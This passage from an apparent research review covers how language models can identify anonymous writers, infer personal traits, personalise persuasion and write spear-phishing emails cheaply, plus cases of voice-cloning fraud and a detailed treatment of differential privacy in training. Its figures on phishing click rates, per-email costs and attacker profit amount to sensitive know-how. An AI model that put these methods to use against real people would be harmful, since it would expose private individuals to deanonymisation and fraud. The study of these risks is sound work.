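| A little familiar | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 84.9% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The large gain in the second row comes from only 19 accounts, so its exact size is uncertain. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gained most on accounts they had a little knowledge of. So even for one model, the amount of public writing that makes someone identifiable depends on how much computation the attacker pays for.

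If Fable 5.2 recognises an unsigned text as the work of a Reddit account, it has linked the text to everything else that account has posted, but not to a legal name. Finding out who owns the account is another step, which may require the kind of search that Lermen and colleagues tested.

### How long the unsigned text must be

Longer texts were easier to attribute in tests by Desai and colleagues. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 4 out of 29 stories under 500 words and 13 out of 30 over 4,000 words. But different people wrote the short and long stories, and those who wrote the long ones may have been better known. Cutting the same person's text to different lengths would be a better test, and some journalists have tried this informally on their own writing.

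In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 125 words from an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series in April 2026. Opus 4.7 named Piper as the most likely author, while ChatGPT and Gemini named two other well-known writers. Opus 4.7 also identified Piper from about 500 words of an unpublished fantasy novel, and from a college application essay written 15 years earlier. Piper used a private mode without saved memory, and got the same result on a friend's computer and through the developer interface, so account information probably didn't reveal the author.

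Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes similar trials by the columnist Megan McArdle, who shortened passages to see how little Opus 4.7 needed.

| McArdle's unpublished text | Fewest words that led to a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Opening of a romance novel, almost 20 years old | 1,441 |
| Opening of a science fiction novel | 1,132 |
| Eulogy for a parent | 124 |

The same model identified McArdle in all three cases, but the length of the shortest text that worked varied more than tenfold. The eulogy was probably closer to McArdle's columns than the novels were. It may also have contained more clues about the author's life, although McArdle had removed some of the most specific ones.

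These cases show that a model can identify a writer from little more than a hundred words, but not how often it does. Both people have published a great deal under their own names. McArdle reported the shortest passages that worked, and the length needed for the eulogy depended on which passage Opus 4.7 was given. Trying many passages and reporting the shortest success makes it look as if less text is needed than would be the case for a passage chosen at random.

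Neither journalist measured how often the model named them as the author of someone else's work. If Opus 4.7 answers "Kelsey Piper" for many essays on politics, a correct answer is weaker evidence that it recognizes her writing. Piper reports one such error, in which the model was given messages by a friend with little public writing and wrongly suggested Piper and another member of the same chat group. She thinks friends pick up each other's writing habits. The mistake could still help an investigator, because it pointed to the right social circle.

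### Writers with a smaller public record

Other informal tests on less famous writers gave conflicting results. *Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Opus 4.7 reliably identified a self-described "minor" internet personality from newly written text, even though its answer to a direct question was that it knew nothing about that person. Familiarity ratings predict identification well on average, but a low rating doesn't guarantee that a particular writer is safe from it.

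In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills reports that Claude couldn't name the author of a full recent blog post, even though the pasted text accidentally included the blog's title. Mills expects, but did not test, that Claude would also fail with a month of daily posts. Piper's friends who publish little under their own names also remained unidentified. In a later article that Weinberg quotes, Piper says that online anonymity is eroding but that "the process is still incomplete".

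A model that has never processed any signed writing by a person can't link their style to their name, even with a thousand pages of their unsigned text. It could identify them only from the content.

Hanna is in this position, since she has written 300 posts under a username but published nothing under her own name. A model might learn to recognise the username from her style. But if she wrote the posts over several years, she may have posted fewer than 50 times in the past year, and Fable 5.2 recognised 13% of comments at that level. Her style alone wouldn't reveal that the username belongs to Hanna Brandt, but the town, job and birthday in her posts could, if an agent with web search finds a page that lists a piano tuner of that name in that town.

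## Does knowing more about a person make a message to them more effective?

Knowing a few facts about someone can make a phishing email more effective, but in the largest trial of political persuasion, using such facts shifted opinions by less than one extra point on a 100-point scale. No experiment has yet shown how people's behaviour changes as the same model receives more data about them.

To influence someone with personal data, a sender must infer traits from the data, adapt a message to those traits, and then change what the person believes or does. A model can succeed at one step and fail at the next. It may correctly infer from Hanna's forum posts that she worries about money but still write a message she ignores.

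### Inferring traits

In 2015, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell used software to predict people's personality from the pages they had liked on Facebook, and compared the predictions with judgments by people who knew them. The software needed about 10 likes to judge personality more accurately than a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a relative and 300 to beat a spouse. On average, its predictions correlated at 0.56 with people's own personality test scores, compared with 0.49 for their friends' judgments.

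*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) explains that such software first has to learn from a large dataset of other people's personality scores and digital traces, such as likes or playlists. A language model can work directly from a person's posts. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models real Reddit profiles and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and the top three guesses included the right answer up to 95% of the time. The models did this at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. Anonymising the text first did not prevent the models from inferring these attributes.

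These percentages combine easy and hard cases. For example, a random guess about someone's sex is right half the time. Privacy researchers also sometimes count details that the person stated outright as inferences. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) uses "inference" only for conclusions that go beyond what someone wrote. If Hanna mentions that she tunes pianos, a model can identify her job by repeating what she wrote, but estimating her income requires information about what piano tuners earn.

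Personality is still hard to infer, even with newer models. In the digital twin experiments, Facebook posts did not help consistently, and even twins built from long interviews only matched the correlation of 0.56 that the 2015 software achieved, although the studies used different people and tests.

### Debating with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short debates with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic sociodemographic facts about the participant. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive, which is 81.2% higher than even odds.

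That result combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of having the personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the second effect. The original paper reported a significant difference, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. Converted in the same way, this estimate means GPT-4 with the data would win about 60% of such comparisons against GPT-4 without it, with a plausible range of 49% to 69%. The experiment was too small to show whether a few demographic facts help.

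*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) misreads the larger number, 81.2%, as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, and calls the role of personalisation decisive. In its own experiment, every group read personalised texts except the control group, which read neutral ones, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of personalisation either.

### Matching a message to a personality

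Tests of messages matched to personality have had better results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. Messages that ChatGPT wrote for a particular psychological profile had significantly more influence than ones that weren't personalised.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a similar result for real political adverts from Facebook. Software scored how much each advert would appeal to people who are open to new experiences, and participants took a test of the same trait. The researchers then calculated how far apart the two were:

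mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(advert's openness)|

Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. If someone is one standard deviation above average and the advert is half a standard deviation below, the mismatch is 1.5. Samples of 440 and 804 people rated adverts as more persuasive when the mismatch was smaller. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies that tested pop-up warnings on such adverts, and the matched adverts kept an advantage.

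But people can rate an advert as persuasive without being persuaded by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes, and describes experiments in which a chatbot's style changed how much people trusted it without consistently changing what they donated to charity. The advert ratings therefore show that people prefer messages that suit their personality, but not that such messages change anyone's vote.

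### Large political trials

Trials that measured political opinions found smaller effects or none. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages for individual participants based on their demographic and political attributes. The messages changed opinions, but no more than GPT-4's generic messages did. Using more or different attributes made no difference. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

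One possible reason is that the best argument for a policy is much the same for everyone. Another is that GPT-4 inaccurately represented what small demographic groups believe. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts caution that they tested only one model and one way of prompting it, so better methods might still show a benefit.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) later tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model that argued for one side. In some conversations, the model had information about the person in advance, including their initial opinion and their reasons for it. In some versions, the researchers also used nine demographic and political facts about the person to train the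 model or choose its replies. The table compares the effect of this information with those of other changes.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Using information about the person | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times the computation | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
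| Using a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The models shifted opinions by 8.34 points on average when given a simple instruction to be persuasive, and personal information added roughly a twentieth to that. No method of personalisation added more than a point in any of the three experiments.

The trial measures only the value of having information about a person before the conversation starts. A model that starts with none can still tailor its replies to what the person writes. The conversations lasted seven turns on average, long enough for people to explain what they cared about. Prior information might matter more in a single email or advert, where the sender gets no reply.

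### When the guess is wrong

Tailoring can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer research charities, half written by GPT-4.5 and half by humans. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some suited the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might read a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Participants then divided a bonus of ten cents between themselves and the charities.

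Caffier and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 658 and 642 people. They report a penalty for wrongly tailored posts in the first experiment and a gain from correctly tailored ones in the second. It isn't clear why each effect appeared only once, but the first result means that a tailored message depends on the accuracy of the inference behind it. If correct tailoring improves the result by g, wrong tailoring worsens it by l, and the sender guesses correctly with probability a, then the average gain is:

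average gain = a × g − (1 − a) × l

Suppose that a correct guess about a person adds 2 points to a message's effect and a wrong one subtracts 3. Tailoring then helps on average only if more than 60% of guesses are right. At Staab and colleagues' 85% accuracy, it would add an average of 1.25 points. But a message that uses four traits, each inferred with 85% accuracy, gets all four right only 52% of the time if the errors are independent. Using more traits gives the sender more chances to be wrong, which may be one reason extra attributes did not help in the political trials.

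### Phishing emails

Fraud researchers can measure behaviour directly by sending a harmless phishing email and recording who clicks the link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, with 101 people recruited mostly around universities. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and had given their university and field of work. An AI agent searched the web for each person, usually using two to five sources, and compiled a profile of their interests, projects and colleagues. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

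Fifty-four percent of people who received an AI-written email based on their profile clicked on the link, compared with 12% of those who received ordinary spam. Each AI email cost about four cents, whereas a person took 34 minutes to gather the same information and write an email.

The detailed profiles can't be credited with the whole difference, because a third group received an email written by human experts that also got clicks from 54%. The experts had written a single text about research jobs for students of any subject and sent it to everyone in the group, so knowing that the recipients were students or researchers was apparently enough to reach that rate. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large benefit from the profiles. The result also depends on how good the generic email is. In an earlier experiment with 112 people, *Devising and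 Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), generic emails got clicks from 19% to 28% of recipients.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested the method on a much larger scale, as part of security training at a German university. They searched the web for the email addresses of 7,741 staff and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. Small open models, running on the researchers' own computers, turned the first five search results into a profile and wrote a matching email, typically an invitation to a conference or a collaboration. Each AI email cost about three cents. The click rate was 10.0% for the AI-personalised emails, 3.9% for generic ones, and 24.2% for emails personalised by a human expert.

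The comparison of 10.0% with 3.9% is not quite fair, because most generic emails went to staff with no public information, who may use email differently. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to a random sample of staff who did have public information. Staff with public information clicked on 10.4% of the personalised emails that reached them and 5.9% of the generic ones. That makes the click rate for personalised emails about 1.8 times as high, compared with about 2.6 times in the headline figures. The emails also differed in subject, with the generic ones about a password reset or a staff survey, so part of the remaining gap may come from the subject rather than the personal data.

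Both click rates might be higher elsewhere. The university had warned its staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming.

### When a longer profile did worse

Czybik and colleagues divided the staff into three groups by the length of each person's AI-written profile. The table shows the click rates for emails that reached their recipients, with both kinds of generic email combined.

| Length of profile | Personalised | Generic |
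|---|---|---|
| Up to 476 tokens | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| 477 to 656 tokens | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| More than 656 tokens | 6.3% | 5.5% |

Using personal information made emails barely more effective on the people with the longest profiles. These people clicked on generic emails about as often as the others did, which suggests they weren't harder to fool in general, but these rates are each based on only 10 to 12 clicks.

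Czybik and colleagues think their models handled long profiles badly. In their view, a model with little information reused the few facts it had, but with more information it paraphrased and wrote less specifically about the person. However, the measured differences in the emails were small. The median share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email was 17% for the longest profiles and 18% for the others.

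Other differences between the people may also explain the result. Nobody can randomly assign someone a long public record, and university staff who have one are probably often senior researchers. They may receive so many dubious conference invitations that they ignore a new one, however well it matches their work. The table therefore doesn't show what would happen if an attacker learned more about the same person.

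### Four amounts of data, one model

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o different amounts of information about the people it wrote phishing emails to. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for details about their jobs, and the model wrote each person eight emails, two at each level of detail. Participants, who knew the emails were fake, rated how convincing each one was and chose what they would do with it.

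| Information given to GPT-4o | Convincingness (0 to 100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

More information made the messages more effective, but adding job responsibilities did not increase the share of people who would open the link. Only the last level of information was clearly better than the first.

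The type of information may matter more than the amount. At the highest level, GPT-4o had a coworker's name but didn't always use it. When an email came from a named person who mentioned the coworker, 47.3% of participants would have opened the link. The other 58 emails at that level persuaded only 12 participants (about 21%), a lower share than the emails that mentioned just the workplace. GPT-4o chose which emails would mention the coworker, so the two sets may have differed in other ways, but the figures suggest that the coworker's name produced much of the gain.

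Details helped only if they fitted the person's work. One participant became suspicious because an email mentioned lesson plans, which the participant never prepares. Personal details came up in 61% of the explanations of why an email was convincing and in 31% of the explanations of why one was not. The participants had supplied the details themselves, so GPT-4o had accurate information, which an attacker working from web searches would not always have.

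This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a dose-response curve, but it measures only what people say they would do. Czybik and colleagues measured real clicks, but did not control how much information existed about each person. Hackenburg and Margetts varied the number of attributes and measured opinions, but found no benefit at any level. To measure a proper curve, which is still missing, researchers would have to give the same model randomly chosen amounts of data about each person and record what people do in response. One obstacle is that sending targeted deceptions to real people raises ethical problems, which is why volunteers only judged the emails in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which builds them from people's social media posts.

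### Fraud with a familiar voice

Criminals who clone voices also exploit relationships. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who received a call in August 2026 from someone who sounded like an acquaintance and said that a relative was in hospital. The man transferred 95,990 rupees in less than an hour. The real acquaintance had not called. The blog article *The Three-Second Theft* (2026) recounts a 2025 case in Florida, in which a retiree heard what seemed to be her daughter crying after a car accident and gave a courier $15,000 in cash. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports another case in which the supposed caller was the victim's child.

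These cases show that such calls can work on people who know the voice well, which the listening studies did not test. How often the calls work is unclear, because news reports rarely cover the ones that fail. It's also hard to prove afterwards that AI produced the voice. Without a recording, investigators have only the memory of a frightened person, who might have mistaken a human impostor for their child.

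Official statistics are of little help so far. Seth writes that India has no separate national figure for voice-cloning fraud, although it recorded about 2.8 million complaints of cyber fraud in 2025. According to *The Three-Second Theft*, the FBI's April 2026 internet crime report was the first to list AI-enabled fraud as a separate category.

A caller needs little information for this kind of fraud. A few seconds of speech can be enough to clone a voice, and beyond that the caller needs only a phone number and the knowledge that two people are close. A criminal could clone Hanna's voice from her fifteen-second clip, but would also have to find out who her parents are and how to reach them. Knowing her personality and political views would hardly help.

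### What cheaper targeting changes

AI can increase the total harm from targeted messages even if each message is no more persuasive than one written by a person. An attacker gains from targeting someone if the expected income exceeds the cost:

expected profit = p × q × m − c

Here p is the chance that the person clicks, q the chance that a click leads to a payment, m the size of that payment and c the cost of preparing the message. Heiding and colleagues assume a payment of $136. For q they use 2.35%, the typical rate at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers, because they found no credible figure for fraud.

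At a click rate of 54%, whether a human or an AI writes the message, a target is worth about $1.73 on average. If a human spends 34 minutes writing it and could earn $5.47 an hour elsewhere, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use, the message costs $3.10 and the attacker loses money. An AI message costs five cents, including a share of the web address it comes from, so the attacker makes $1.68 and an ordinary person becomes worth targeting.

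These profit estimates are probably too high, because the calculation leaves out the work of turning a click into money. An attacker also has to build the system first, which Heiding and colleagues estimate costs about $16,000. Under the same assumptions, it would take about 10,000 targets to recover that amount.

AI can write less effective messages than a human and still do more damage, because it writes them much faster. In Czybik and colleagues' study, a human expert needed seven minutes per person. In 50 hours, the expert could write about 430 emails and, at a click rate of 24.2%, get about 100 clicks. In the same time, a single graphics processor produced 4,010 emails, which would get about 400 clicks at a rate of 10.0%. An attacker who wants access to an organisation's network may need only one click.

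The same applies to political or health messages. If personal data adds only half a point to a message's effect, paying a writer to tailor it to each reader makes little sense, but a model can do it for almost nothing. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers used publicly available models to quickly produce 102 blog articles of tailored health disinformation.

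The price of the data still limits who becomes a target. Searching the web for Hanna's email address costs very little, but linking her forum account to her name could cost $1 to $4, based on the deanonymisation experiment described earlier. That would use up most or all of the expected $1.73. A criminal who emails thousands of people would therefore probably rely on what is already public under her name. A stalker or a former partner might be willing to pay the extra few dollars to read her 300 posts.

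## How far does differential privacy protect one person?

Differential privacy can make it very unlikely that a model will repeat a phone number that appears in one training record. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of records from one person grows, unless the developer trains the model so that the guarantee covers everything each person contributed. Differential privacy doesn't limit what a model can do with a photo, voice clip or post that a user gives it.

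### The definition

Differential privacy compares training with a particular record and training without it. A training process A satisfies the definition if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy requires randomness in training, so the same data can produce different models. Epsilon (ε) limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result. At an epsilon of 0.1, the change can multiply that probability by at most about 1.11, and at an epsilon of 2, by at most about 7.4.

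Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning*, 2026) notes that developers usually set it far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data. With a delta of 1/n, the definition would allow a process to pick one of those people at random and publish that person's full record.

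The guarantee holds whatever anyone later does with the model, as long as they don't go back to the original data. It therefore covers attacks not yet invented. If a developer uses the same data for further training or analysis, the privacy losses add up.

### How private training works

The standard method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. DP-SGD changes this procedure, as Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*:

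1. The software draws a random batch of B records.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record, where ordinary training needs only the average.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit C, the software shrinks it to length C, so no record can have more influence than that on one update.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the sum, and divides by B.
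5. It updates the weights with the result and draws the next batch.

The update in step 4 is:

update = (1/B) × (sum of clipped gradients + noise)

The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier. Before training, an accounting program calculates how large σ must be to keep the total privacy loss over all updates below the chosen epsilon and delta. Batches are chosen at random, so an attacker can't be sure that a record was in any particular batch. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that this reduces the privacy loss from each update.

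VaultGemma-1B, which was pretrained with differential privacy, shows why a model can still learn under these conditions. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a noise multiplier of about 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 stretches of text. One stretch can shift the sum of gradients by at most C, which is similar in size to the noise in a single coordinate. A pattern shared by half of the batch can shift the sum by up to 259,000 times C, so the noise hardly affects the pattern.

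### What epsilon rules out

The definition limits membership inference directly. Let S be the set of models that would lead an attacker to flag Hanna's record as a member. If the record was in the training data, the probability of such a model is the attacker's true positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

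At an epsilon of 2 and a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker can detect at most about 7.4% of members. At an epsilon of 5, e^ε is 148, so the formula gives a limit of 148%, which rules out nothing. Applying the definition to the records that the attacker doesn't flag gives a second limit:

true positive rate ≤ 1 − (1 − false positive rate − δ) / e^ε

For an epsilon of 5, this is 99.3%. If delta is negligible, the two limits together also cap the AUC at e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The table shows the lower of the two limits in each case.

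| Epsilon | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.525 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 14.8% | 0.993 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.9997 |

These figures are upper limits on how well any attack could do, and real attacks may succeed much less often. But a developer who trains with an epsilon of 8 can't cite the guarantee as evidence that a person's membership in the training data is hidden.

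The same epsilon gives much better protection against extraction. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, show that an attacker's chance of extracting a secret is at most:

extraction rate ≤ e^ε × κ + δ

Here κ is the chance of guessing the secret without the model's help. The limit applies however many prompts the attacker sends, as long as κ is calculated for the number of final guesses they make. If all ten digits of Hanna's phone number are random, one guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right. With an epsilon of 5, the limit before adding delta is about 148 in ten billion. Adding a delta of one in 100,000, a common choice in fine-tuning, raises the limit to about one in 100,000, and nearly all of that comes from delta.

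With an epsilon of 5, an attacker can therefore be almost certain whether a person's data was used in training, yet have practically no chance of extracting a number that appears in only one record. Facts that are easy to guess don't get this protection. If an attacker can infer Hanna's nationality from her name 60% of the time, the formula allows a model to reveal it every time.

### Several records from one person

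All these limits assume that the two datasets differ in one record. If Hanna contributed five records, removing them one at a time changes the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε each time. For k records, the guarantee becomes:

epsilon for the person = k × ε

delta for the person = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With a record-level epsilon of 2, Hanna's five records therefore have a combined epsilon of 10, and a delta of one in 100,000 grows to 3.4%. At that level, the guarantee no longer rules out an attacker identifying her as a member almost every time. To give her an epsilon of 2 across all five records, the developer would have to train with a record-level epsilon of 0.4, or about 0.007 to cover her 300 forum posts.

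Multiplying epsilon by k slightly overstates the loss of protection when a record occurs k times. For guarantees without a delta, Che and colleagues calculated the largest possible gap between the true and false positive rates. With two copies at an epsilon of 1, that gap is 63 percentage points, compared with 76 if epsilon is simply doubled. The correction doesn't help much in Hanna's case, because with five records at an epsilon of 2 the gap can still reach 99.6 points.

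Protecting individual records does not necessarily protect the person they describe. *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains* (2026) points out that protecting one item may not hide patterns across a whole document or conversation. If Hanna mentions piano tuning in a hundred posts, hiding the influence of any one post does little to hide her job.

People also contribute very different amounts of data. In the Enron email data that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had two training records, the average was 13.2, and the most prolific sender had 5,049. With a record-level epsilon of 2, the simple conversion gives the median sender an epsilon of 4 and the most prolific sender one of over 10,000.

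### Training that protects whole users

User-level privacy applies the same definition to datasets that differ by all of one user's records. A developer can achieve it by keeping at most k records per user and adding enough noise to protect any group of k records. This works with existing DP-SGD software but discards any records beyond k from prolific users.

The software can instead draw a batch of users rather than records. It averages the gradients of a few of each user's records, clips that average and then adds noise as before. A person with 5,049 emails then has no more influence on an update than a person with one.

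Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails and on summaries of books to measure how much user-level differential privacy worsens the model's predictions. For the summaries, they protected each book as if it were a user, because the data didn't name the authors. The table gives the model's perplexity on text outside the training set. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better.

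| User-level epsilon | Enron emails | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 18.6 | 24.1 |
| 8 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 27.2 |
| 1 | 33.4 | 27.3 |
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 27.4 |

Most of the loss in model performance comes from introducing any user-level protection. On the emails, going from no privacy to an epsilon of 8 raised perplexity by 9.7, and lowering epsilon to 0.5 raised it by another 6.8. An organisation that has accepted the first loss may therefore accept the smaller second one in return for a much stronger guarantee.

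At an epsilon of 1, drawing batches of users gave a perplexity of 33.4 on the emails, only slightly better than the 33.5 from limiting the records per user. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) found that drawing batches of users had a clearer advantage when the privacy requirement was strict or more computation was available. It also did better when each user's records were diverse.

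Few developers have used these methods so far. Ganesh and Charles (2025) observe in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that most work on differential privacy protects individual examples. One obstacle is that no well-known software library for private training readily offers user-level sampling, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), so a developer has to attach a user's identity to every record, then change how the software forms batches and clips gradients.

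A more recent approach uses private data only to set the weights for mixing public datasets. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026), the private data are Enron emails, and the software computes and clips one averaged gradient per user before it adjusts the weights.

All of these methods depend on knowing which records belong to the same person. The Enron experiment treated each sender's address as a separate user, so someone who wrote from two addresses would have twice the stated epsilon.

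### VaultGemma's guarantee

Most differentially private training so far has been fine-tuning, which leaves the pretraining data unprotected. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, because it may have memorised personal details during pretraining.

*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that Pythia-1B could often still reproduce more than 460 passages from its pretraining data after differentially private fine-tuning on other data. Training an added prefix instead of the original weights reduced the number to about 430 at an epsilon of 0.1.

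VaultGemma avoids this gap because its developers used DP-SGD throughout pretraining, with an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about one in nine billion. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one. The privacy accounting covers the use of a sequence in many training batches, but it treats two sequences that contain the same text as separate units.

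This matters for Hanna, whose phone number appears on twelve web pages. If each page ends up in a different sequence, the guarantee for her number has an epsilon of 24. Combining the group-privacy conversion with Che and colleagues' extraction limit, and assuming that all ten digits are random, gives these limits on the chance of extracting it:

| Sequences containing the number | Highest possible extraction rate |
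|---|---|
| 1 | Less than one in a billion |
| 10 | 6% |
| 11 | 42% |
| 12 | No limit |

The guarantee covers eleven sequences but not twelve, and fewer if the attacker can guess the area code. Sinha and colleagues drew some documents into the training mixture up to seven times, though they drew documents from most sources fewer than three times. At seven draws per page, two pages would exceed the limit.

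In practice, the model seems to retain much less than this allows. Sinha and colleagues gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even counting near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model showed some. The test covered samples from across the training data and did not target personal details that occur many times.

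Privacy also came with a large loss of ability. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with 39.8% for Gemma-3-1B, a similar-sized model trained without privacy protection. The scores were much closer on questions about everyday social situations, at 46.2% and 49.3%. One would expect private training to lower trivia scores most, because trivia depends on retaining specific facts, some of which appear in few documents. Gemma-3-1B also had a newer design and training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap. Sinha and colleagues consider VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

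### Clipping and noise in fine-tuning

Noor and colleagues repeated their canary experiment with two kinds of protection, using the same four small models and secrets. They clipped the gradients in both versions and added noise in only one, which gave that version a record-level epsilon of 5 and a delta of one in 100,000.

Clipping alone delayed extraction for some models but didn't reliably prevent it. With clipping, LLaMA-3.2-1B repeated 2.2% of the canaries that appeared ten times, compared with 64.4% without protection. It repeated all the canaries that appeared fifty times, with or without clipping. Clipping made almost no difference to VaultGemma-1B at fifty copies, and for Gemma-3-1B it raised the extraction rate from 61.7% to 83.3%.

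Clipping limits how far a record can move the model's weights in one update, but a record used in enough updates can keep pushing them in the same direction. Clipping without added noise also provides no differential privacy guarantee.

Noor and colleagues extracted no canaries from the models trained with noise in 9,600 attempts, which covered 800 canaries, four models and three training runs of each model. They also found none when they let each model answer ten times at random. In separate runs with epsilons of 3, 5 and 8, they again extracted none, whether there were one, ten or fifty copies of each canary.

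The result is strong but can't show that extraction is impossible. There were 240 attempts per model to extract canaries with fifty copies. Even if those attempts were independent, a true extraction rate of about 1.2% would produce no successes in 5% of such experiments. Noor and colleagues note that more attempts or better prompts might succeed.

Differential privacy made the models considerably worse at their tasks. The table compares training without it and with it, at an epsilon of 5. The first task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The second was to list the personal information in a text, where a perfect score is 1.

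| Model | Sentence task, unprotected | Epsilon 5 | Personal information task, unprotected | Epsilon 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 78.8% | 47.4% | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.5% | 73.8% | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 74.6% | 58.0% | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 54.1% | 32.4% | 0.97 | 0.63 |

A model that has learned little from its training data will also repeat little of it, so part of the protection could reflect poor training. The runs with settings chosen separately for each model suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. With those settings and an epsilon of 5, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.96 on the personal information task, compared with 0.995 without protection, and still didn't repeat any canary, even at fifty copies. Its accuracy on the sentence task also fell less, from 87.2% to 79.2%, but LLaMA's accuracy on that task was again only 47.2%.

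### Why the models leaked less than the guarantee allows

The guarantee can't explain the result at fifty copies, because it covers one training record and each copy of a canary was a separate record. The simple conversion from one record to several gives fifty copies an epsilon of 250. It gives no protection at four or more copies, because delta then exceeds 1. More exact calculations for DP-SGD would extend the protection to more copies, but probably not to fifty.

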